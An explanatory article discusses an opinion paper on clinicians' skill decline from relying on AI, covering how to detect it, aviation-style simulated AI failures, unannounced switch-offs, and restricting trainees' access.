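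Detecting a decline in one doctor's skill from routine work alone would be slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one in a single doctor, a clinic would need about 820 examinations before the change and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. A test using images or recorded examinations with known answers would need far fewer cases, because it could include many lesions of the kind that doctors miss. Such a test would measure whether a doctor can recognise an adenoma, but it might not measure whether she still searches for one carefully in routine work.

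Their most distinctive proposal is to simulate AI failures. European pilots must complete 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Clinicians could practise on cases in which the AI goes wrong, then discuss why they trusted or overrode it. Sixteen hours a year, the pilots' average, would be enough for 480 scans at two minutes each. Where AI has become routine, hospitals could also switch it off without warning to see whether staff can manage without it.

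This kind of practice could teach clinicians something that a course on AI does not. The doctors in the first Lahore trial had 20 hours of instruction, and wrong advice still misled them. Simulated failures would give clinicians immediate feedback on their mistakes, and might train them to notice when they start disagreeing with the system unusually often. But the paper is an opinion piece with no new data, so it doesn't show whether the training improves the catch rate. The training could also make clinicians suspicious of a good system and raise their wrongful override rate, so a trial should measure both rates.

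The comparison with aviation is imperfect, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge. Patients vary more than aircraft do, and aviation has better-funded central bodies to enforce its rules. Language models also lack stated limits like the maximum crosswind for an automatic landing system, and they can give wrong answers confidently, so a doctor may not know when to take over. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing reduce it step by step or switch it off. A radiologist can do the same only if her department lets her work without the software.

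Trainees may need different protection because they are still acquiring the skills that experienced clinicians risk losing. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. The Norwegian trial doesn't test this, since even its least experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies. A hospital could start by having trainees record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, and by testing them regularly without it. If their unaided results stopped improving, the hospital could delay their access to the AI.
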